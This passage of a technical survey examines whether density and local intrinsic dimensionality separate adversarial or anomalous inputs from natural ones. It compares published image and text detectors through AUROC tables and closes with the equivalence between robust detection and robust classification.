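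Even within one Gaussian, M² measures only the total squared deviation from the mean, not how that deviation is spread across directions. A point that lies ten standard deviations from the mean in one direction and exactly at the mean in the other 99 has M² = 100, the ideal value, although such a point would practically never occur. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) test for this kind of mismatch in *The Signal in the Noise*. They use a flow to turn an image into a noise vector, whose coordinates should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian. One statistic compares the distribution of the coordinates with that Gaussian, and another looks for correlations between them. The detector compares both statistics with their values on normal data and uses the more extreme result.

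They report that this test consistently beat both the likelihood and a single-image typicality test on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA. A Gaussian class model could use a similar test after dividing each deviation by its standard deviation. But that test would need every eigenvector and would be sensitive to noise that isn't spherical.

### Thresholds for each class

The simplest way to correct for unequal dimensions is to set a separate threshold for each class, using held-out members of that class. In the two-class example, this returns the limit on M² to 124 for both classes, and the detector then catches over 99% of the anomalies made by moving a member of the 5-dimensional class a distance of 1 in a random direction.

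Each class needs enough held-out data to set its threshold, though. With 100 images, only five determine where the top 5% begins, so the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 10%. Even with separate thresholds, anomalies can still pass as members of a noisy class, as the earlier example showed.

### Likelihood ratios and dimension

A likelihood ratio compares the model's density with that of a second, more general model. The relative Mahalanobis distance is based on this idea. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point, so the ratio doesn't depend on the coordinates. For images, the second model is often trained on distorted training data. Another version uses the size of the compressed image file to correct for how simple the image is.

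Kamkari and colleagues instead use two thresholds, accepting an input only if its likelihood and the model's local dimension around it are both high. They compared these methods using the same trained flows, and the table gives the AUROC for each.

| Normal data and anomalies | Likelihood | Compression correction | Likelihood ratio | Likelihood and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, MNIST | 7.3% | 93.9% | 66.6% | 95.1% |
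| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 6.3% | 83.5% | 29.9% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 39.1% | 47.9% | 39.6% | 65.5% |
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 100.0% | 94.5% | 94.4% | 100.0% |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 77.1% | 30.2% | 98.7% |
| SVHN, CelebA | 99.6% | 63.9% | 9.9% | 99.6% |

The compression correction and the likelihood ratio detected anomalies better than likelihood alone where likelihood had failed, but worse where it had worked. Users can't tell which case applies if they don't know whether future anomalies will be simpler or more complex than the normal data. The relative Mahalanobis distance did better in its own tests, so how much a ratio helps depends heavily on the second model.

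The results for combining likelihood with local dimension are optimistic because, at each false-alarm rate, they use the best pair of thresholds, which can be found only by looking at the anomalies. Likelihood alone is a special case of the method, so by this measure the combination can never do worse than likelihood alone. The method also takes a lot of computation, because estimating the local dimension requires a full matrix of derivatives for each input, which Bomatter and colleagues consider impractical for modern flows.

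In a Gaussian mixture with one component per class, the local dimension near class k is d_k, so finding it requires no extra computation. But it then tells us nothing about the input beyond its class. A minimum dimension above 5 would reject every normal member of the 5-dimensional class, and a minimum of 5 or less would reject nothing. Adjusting the likelihood threshold to the dimension of each class would be more useful, but setting a threshold for each class on held-out data already does that.

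## Does the density separate adversarial inputs from natural ones?

Ahuja and colleagues found that feature densities could detect some adversarial inputs. The usual explanation is that these inputs leave the low-dimensional structure of natural data. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, summarise earlier work as showing that adversarial inputs have low probability and lie near but not on the data manifold. The reasoning is that an attacker can usually change every coordinate, while natural data vary in only a few directions, so most changes move the input off the manifold.

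The hypothesis can't be true of every attack. Javanmard and Mehrabi cite studies of alterations that stay within the manifold, including one by Stutz and others that treats the resulting mistakes as ordinary errors of generalisation. The hypothesis also leads to different predictions depending on whether it is applied to pixels or to features.

### Leaving the structure in pixel space

Suppose a class of 32 by 32 colour images is modelled with a 12-dimensional subspace of the 3,072-dimensional pixel space. An alteration in a random direction has about 99.6% of its squared length outside the subspace. If it changes every pixel value by 8/255 of the brightness range, its squared length is 3,072 × (8/255)², or about 3.0, so it adds about 3.0/b to the score.

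The 95% threshold for such a class is about 129 above the average score of normal images. Altered images reach it on average only if b is below 0.023. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have an average variance of about 0.06, so the class subspace would have to hold more than about 60% of the variance. Halving the size of the alteration would quarter what it adds to the score, and the subspace would then have to hold about 90%. In the pixel version, larger alterations should therefore be easier to detect, and small ones may be undetectable even if they leave the subspace completely.

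If an adversarial alteration moves an input off the subspace, random noise of the same size should raise the score just as much, so a pixel density would flag a harmlessly grainy photograph as readily as an attack. If the alteration stays inside the subspace, the score hardly changes.

The evidence on pixels is mixed. *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (Shao, Song and Ermon, 2020) cites earlier work in which a generative model of images gave adversarial images lower likelihoods than clean ones. However, *When Not to Classify* (Miller, Wang and Kesidis, 2017) reports that when Carlini and Wagner tested a PCA-based detector, it worked on MNIST but had essentially no power on CIFAR-10. One likely reason is that any change to MNIST's blank corners stands out, whereas photographs vary at least a little everywhere.

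### Leaving the structure in feature space

A successful attack has to move the feature vector across the classifier's decision boundary, so a tiny change in the pixels can produce a large change in the features. But the new vector may land in an empty region or among the features of another class.

Suppose two classes have Gaussian features in 100 directions, and their means are 10 standard deviations apart along one direction. An input altered just enough to reach the boundary is 5 standard deviations from both means in that direction, which adds 25 to its score. The other 99 directions add about 99, for a total of about 124. This is approximately the 95% threshold, so the detector catches about half of such inputs. If the means are 20 standard deviations apart, the total is about 199 and the detector catches nearly all of them. An input that ends up at the other class's mean in that direction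 has an ordinary score in either case.

In feature space, a larger alteration isn't necessarily easier to detect, because the density is lowest between the classes and rises again beyond the boundary. If the feature version of the hypothesis is true, most adversarial inputs end up in the low-density region. If it is false, they look like normal members of the wrong class, and no threshold on the density can separate them from natural inputs.

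### Detectors tuned on attacks

Lee and colleagues tested their Mahalanobis detector, with input preprocessing and features from several layers, on four attacks: FGSM, which takes one step; BIM (the basic iterative method), which repeats that step; and DeepFool and CW (Carlini and Wagner), which look for very small alterations.

In one version of the test, Lee and colleagues trained the logistic regression that sets the layer weights on examples of the attack they were testing, using 10% of the test images. In the other, they trained it only on FGSM examples. The table gives the AUROC for both versions, in that order.

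| Network and data | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 99.8% / 99.5% | 83.4% / 83.4% | 87.3% / 88.0% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 99.9% | 99.2% / 98.3% | 77.6% / 75.6% | 87.1% / 86.2% |
| DenseNet, SVHN | 99.9% | 99.3% / 99.1% | 95.1% / 93.5% | 97.0% / 97.0% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.9% | 99.6% / 98.9% | 91.6% / 78.1% | 95.8% / 93.9% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 99.8% | 96.9% / 96.4% | 85.3% / 82.0% | 91.8% / 91.0% |
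| ResNet, SVHN | 99.6% | 97.2% / 95.4% | 95.7% / 72.2% | 92.2% / 86.7% |

The detector caught FGSM and BIM almost perfectly, whichever attack it was tuned on. It did worse on the two attacks designed to find small alterations. The choice of tuning attack mattered most for DeepFool on the ResNet trained on SVHN, where tuning the detector on FGSM alone lowered its AUROC by 23.5 points. An older detector that combines a kernel density with the classifier's confidence scored 84.3% in that case.

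These results show that the Mahalanobis distances carry information about attacks, but not that adversarial inputs have low density. Logistic regression can give a layer's score a negative weight, so that being unusually close to a class mean counts as a sign of attack. A detector tuned on attacks can therefore have a high AUROC even if adversarial inputs do not have low density.

On the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the older detector had an AUROC of 96.8% for BIM when trained on BIM, but 3.1% when trained on FGSM. An AUROC this far below chance means that, under the rule learned from FGSM, BIM images almost always looked more normal than unaltered ones. Ma and colleagues found the same reversal for a detector that measures the classifier's uncertainty. They suggest that this form of BIM moves inputs well past the decision boundary, where the classifier is very sure of its answer.

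An attack can also raise an image's likelihood. According to Miller and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner tested a kernel density on the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network and found that 80% of images altered by the CW attack had a higher likelihood than their originals. The feature version of the hypothesis is therefore false for that attack and density.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues estimate the dimension of the data around each input instead of its density. Their measure, local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), uses nearly the same formula as the Levina–Bickel estimate at a single point. LID is high when the input's nearest neighbours among normal examples are all about equally far away. Ma and colleagues expect adversarial inputs to have high LID because an adversarial input's neighbours probably come from more than one manifold.

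Such a measure can detect an input that has left a subspace. In an earlier example, a point in a plane had neighbours at distances 1, 1.5 and 2, and the Levina–Bickel estimate was 2.04. If the point moves a distance of 2 straight out of the plane, the distances become 2.24, 2.5 and 2.83. These are more alike, so the estimate rises to 5.6, although the neighbours still lie in a plane.

A point can also get a high LID estimate without leaving the subspace. For example, a point that stays in the plane but lies far from all the data, with neighbours at distances 10, 10.5 and 11, gets an estimate of 14. High LID shows that an input is far from its neighbours relative to their spacing, but not that it has left their subspace.

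Ma and colleagues argue that density can miss differences that local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detects. In their example, a normal and an adversarial point have the same kernel density, 0.92, and the same average distance to their neighbours, but LIDs of 1.53 and 4.36.

A detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) computes LID at every layer of the network and combines the values with logistic regression. To limit computation, it looks for each input's neighbours in random batches of 100 normal images. When the detector was trained and tested on the same attack, its AUROC across five attacks ranged from 92.2% to 99.8% on MNIST, 82.4% to 99.8% on CIFAR-10 and 87.6% to 99.7% on SVHN. When it was trained only on a one-step attack on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on the other four attacks was still between 82.3% and 93.3%.

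As a control, half of the inputs that the detector had to accept in these tests were images with random noise of about the same size as the adversarial alterations. In a sample of CIFAR-10 images, the noisy images had almost the same LID at the output layer as clean ones, while adversarial images had a much higher LID. The size of the alteration therefore can't explain the difference, and the network's response depends on the alteration's direction.

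In the CIFAR-10 network, LID began to separate adversarial images from the rest only in the fully connected layers near the output, and the separation was clearest at the output itself. This supports the feature version of the hypothesis but not the pixel version.

The results also depend heavily on the experimental setup. On CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues report that LID reaches an AUROC of 82.4% on a one-step attack and 98.9% on an optimisation-based attack that follows Carlini and Wagner. Lee and colleagues found the opposite order of difficulty on the same dataset. With their two networks, LID scored 98.2% and 99.7% on FGSM, which is also a one-step attack, but only 80.1% and 82.2% on Carlini and Wagner's attack. The two studies used different networks and probably different attack settings, so an attack's name alone isn't enough to predict how hard it is to detect.

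### Densities fitted without attacked inputs

A cleaner test of the hypothesis is to fit the density to natural data only and flag inputs with low likelihood. Because the detector isn't trained on attacks, it can't learn to reverse the score and flag high likelihoods instead.

Shao and colleagues fitted a mixture of 1,000 Gaussians, each with a diagonal covariance matrix, to the last-layer features of networks trained on CIFAR-100. The mixture does not use class labels. Images altered by FGSM or BIM had lower likelihoods than clean images, and likelihood separated the two groups with an AUROC between 76% and 100%, depending on the attack and the network. This is direct evidence that adversarial inputs from these attacks fall in low-density regions of feature space.

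With fully labelled training data, the mixture did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance, which needs class labels. When the network was trained with only 100 labelled images per class, the mixture was better at detecting small alterations. Detecting these attacks therefore doesn't require one subspace per class.

Shao and colleagues also compared the feature mixture with PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each pixel from the preceding ones. The comparison covered unfamiliar images and misclassified natural images, but not attacks. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the mixture detected SVHN with an AUROC of 95.7%, compared with 20.2% for PixelCNN. PixelCNN's low score is another instance of the likelihood paradox. On TinyImageNet, the AUROCs were 96.8% for the mixture and 82.1% for PixelCNN.

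The feature mixture also gave lower likelihoods to test images the classifier got wrong than to those it got right. PixelCNN's likelihoods hardly differed between the two groups. A low feature density may therefore indicate an unreliable classification, whatever the cause. Miller and colleagues' false-alarm rates are consistent with this. At a setting where their detector wrongly flagged 8.5% of natural CIFAR-10 images, it flagged 15.9% of those the classifier got wrong.

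### Disagreement between the density and the classifier

Miller and colleagues fitted a separate density for each class and layer, again without using adversarial inputs. Many network units can't output negative numbers, so for layers of such units they fitted Gaussian mixtures to the logarithms of the features.

Their detector looks for an input that fits the predicted class too badly and another class too well. For a new input, it takes the class that the network predicts and the class with the highest density among the rest, which is probably the class of the original image. It scales the two densities to sum to one, which gives the probabilities P_c. It does the same with the network's own probabilities for the two classes, which gives Q_c. The basic score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

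D = Σ_c P_c log(P_c / Q_c)

D is zero when the densities and the network agree, and about 3.8 when the densities give the original class 90% and the network gives it 1%.

However, scaling the densities removes their overall level. An input that becomes a million times less likely under both classes keeps the same P_c and score. The basic detector therefore measures disagreement between the densities and the classifier. Its success is weaker evidence that adversarial inputs fall outside the structure of the data.

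Their preferred version computes this score for every pair of features in a layer, adds the scores within each layer, and uses the highest total. It also gives more weight to disagreements between classes that the network rarely confuses. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 92.7% for FGSM attacks and 91.1% for CW attacks. A kernel density that uses only the predicted class and one layer scored 82.7% for FGSM.

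On MNIST, the detector's AUROC was 98.9% for JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount. But JSMA leaves visible specks, and counting the separate white regions in each image gave an AUROC of 97%, so a high AUROC on such an attack is weak evidence of a density's value. The densities never used attacked inputs, but Miller and colleagues designed the preferred version after earlier ones had performed less well on JSMA and CW, so these tests aren't completely independent of its design.

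They also varied the strength of the attacks. At the weakest CW setting on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was only 71.1%, but just 31% of the attacks changed the classification. Both figures tended to rise with strength, though FGSM showed no clear trend. These results partly match the prediction that larger alterations are easier to detect, and they show why a detection figure needs to be reported with the attack's strength and success rate.

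### A union of subspaces for text

*SCAD* (2024), an anonymous manuscript, tests the union-of-subspaces model most directly, using text. It represents each document as 768 numbers from the language model BERT. It then groups the clean documents by sparse subspace clustering, which writes each point as a combination of a few others, and finds 5 to 8 subspaces per dataset. Within each group, it uses PCA to keep enough directions to hold 95% of the variance.

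The method assigns a new document to the subspace with the smallest residual, then scores it by the Gaussian density of its projection inside that subspace. Because the score leaves out the residual, a document far outside every subspace would still pass if its projection were ordinary. This is the opposite of how the residual-only detectors for images work, and it doesn't test whether attacks move documents out of the subspaces.

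The manuscript reports results for two attacks that mainly change characters, TextBugger and DeepWordBug, and two that replace words, BERT-Attack and TextFooler. The table gives the AUROC with the full training data. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, and Yelp contains business reviews.

| Attack | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 91.5% | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| DeepWordBug | 87.9% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
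| BERT-Attack | 92.7% | 97.6% | 96.0% |
| TextFooler | 88.8% | 97.1% | 98.1% |

The average is 94.9%, compared with 82.8% for a version of Lee and colleagues' detector. The lead over the best competing method is less than one point on SST-2 and IMDB and about 5 to 7 points on Yelp.

Another test used attacks that push documents well beyond the decision boundary. Under the feature version, class densities should be worse at detecting these. The AUROC of a detector that fits a density to each labelled class was 0.8 to 8.5 points lower than on the ordinary attacks, while *SCAD*'s changed by between −1.2 and +2.0 points. The manuscript suggests that the method is more robust to such inputs because it doesn't use class labels.

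Two errors in the manuscript are reasons for caution. The printed decision rule flags documents whose likelihood is above the threshold, which contradicts the rest of the method. The claimed lower bound on the probability of success is calculated for inputs that follow the clean distribution, so it can't guarantee that the detector catches attacks.

The detectors differ in what they learned from attacks before the test:

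| Detector | Attacked inputs used in fitting | Test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | The tested attack | CW, CIFAR-10, ResNet | 95.8% |
| Lee and colleagues | FGSM only | CW, CIFAR-10, ResNet | 93.9% |
| Ma and colleagues | The tested attack | Optimisation-based attack, CIFAR-10 | 98.9% |
| Ma and colleagues | A one-step attack only | Optimisation-based attack, CIFAR-10 | 93.3% |
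| Miller and colleagues | None | CW, CIFAR-10 | 91.1% |
| Shao and colleagues | None | FGSM and BIM, CIFAR-100 | 76% to 100% |
| *SCAD* | None | Four text attacks, three datasets | 87.9% to 98.1% |

The networks and attack settings differ across the rows, so the results can't be used to rank the methods. But they show that a method can sometimes detect a fixed attack well without examples of it.

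### Low dimension and robust classification

Javanmard and Mehrabi ask whether a classifier must give up accuracy to resist attacks when the data are low-dimensional. One of their models has two classes that are Gaussian in k hidden coordinates z, with means μ and −μ and variance 1 in every direction. Each data point is x = φ(Wz), where the matrix W maps the hidden coordinates into a much higher-dimensional space and φ is an increasing function applied to each coordinate.

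In the simplest case, the classes are equally common and the model omits φ, so the data lie exactly in a subspace. The most accurate classifier then recovers z from x and picks the class with the nearer mean. It ignores any part of an alteration perpendicular to the subspace. The rest of an alteration of length ε can move z by at most ε/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of W, the smallest factor by which W stretches any vector.

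If μ has length 2, this classifier misclassifies 2.3% of unaltered inputs. With σ = 50, an alteration of length 2 moves z by at most 0.04, so the worst-case error is 2.5%. With σ = 1, the same alteration can move z by 2, which can raise the worst-case error to 50%.

Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that if σ grows fast enough with the ambient dimension, the most accurate classifier also becomes as robust as any classifier can be. With models fitted to MNIST, they also found that the gap between the best classifier's ordinary and worst-case error vanished as the models' rank fell relative to the ambient dimension. However, they construct another classifier for which the gap doesn't close. Low-dimensional data make it possible to combine accuracy with robustness, but a trained network may not achieve both.

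These results help explain why leaving the subspace could fool a network, though they aren't about detection. In the linear case, the best classifier ignores the residual. An attack that works by leaving the subspace must therefore exploit a network's response to directions that carry no information about the class.

### Detection and classification are closely related

Florian Tramèr showed that detecting adversarial inputs robustly is about as hard as classifying them robustly, if we ignore computing time. Suppose that, for 90% of natural inputs, a classifier with a detector accepts and correctly classifies the input, and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within distance ε. One can convert it into a classifier that never rejects these inputs and still classifies them correctly after alterations of up to ε/2.

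For any input, the new classifier searches all points within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and returns that point's class. If someone has altered a natural input by at most ε/2, the original is within the search area, so the search will find at least one accepted point. Any accepted point in that area is within ε/2 of the altered input and therefore within ε of the original, so its class is correct by the guarantee.

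Conversely, a classifier that resists alterations of up to ε/2 can be used to build a detector for alterations of up to ε. The detector accepts an input only if the classifier gives the same answer everywhere within ε/2 of it. If it accepts an input that has been altered by up to ε, the point halfway to the original is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier must assign both the same class as that point.

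This makes strong claims of robust detection easier to judge. In 2022, Javanmard and Mehrabi put the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 without extra training data at 60% under alterations of up to 8/255 per pixel. A detector with the 90% guarantee at 16/255 would have implied a classifier with 90% accuracy at 8/255, which is 30 percentage points above that figure.

The argument doesn't rule out an efficient robust detector where no efficient robust classifier exists, because the search it relies on could take far too long to carry out. It also applies only to guarantees that cover every alteration within ε, and an AUROC measured on particular attacks doesn't provide such a guarantee.

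A detector's reported accuracy often falls against attackers who know how it works. A detection rate on fixed attacks therefore directly supports only the claim that the detector can catch inputs from those attacks, at the tested strength and on similar networks. If the detector flags low likelihoods and was fitted without attacked inputs, the rate is also evidence that these inputs fall in low-density regions of its feature space. It doesn't show that all adversarial inputs do, and an attacker needs only one alteration that goes undetected.
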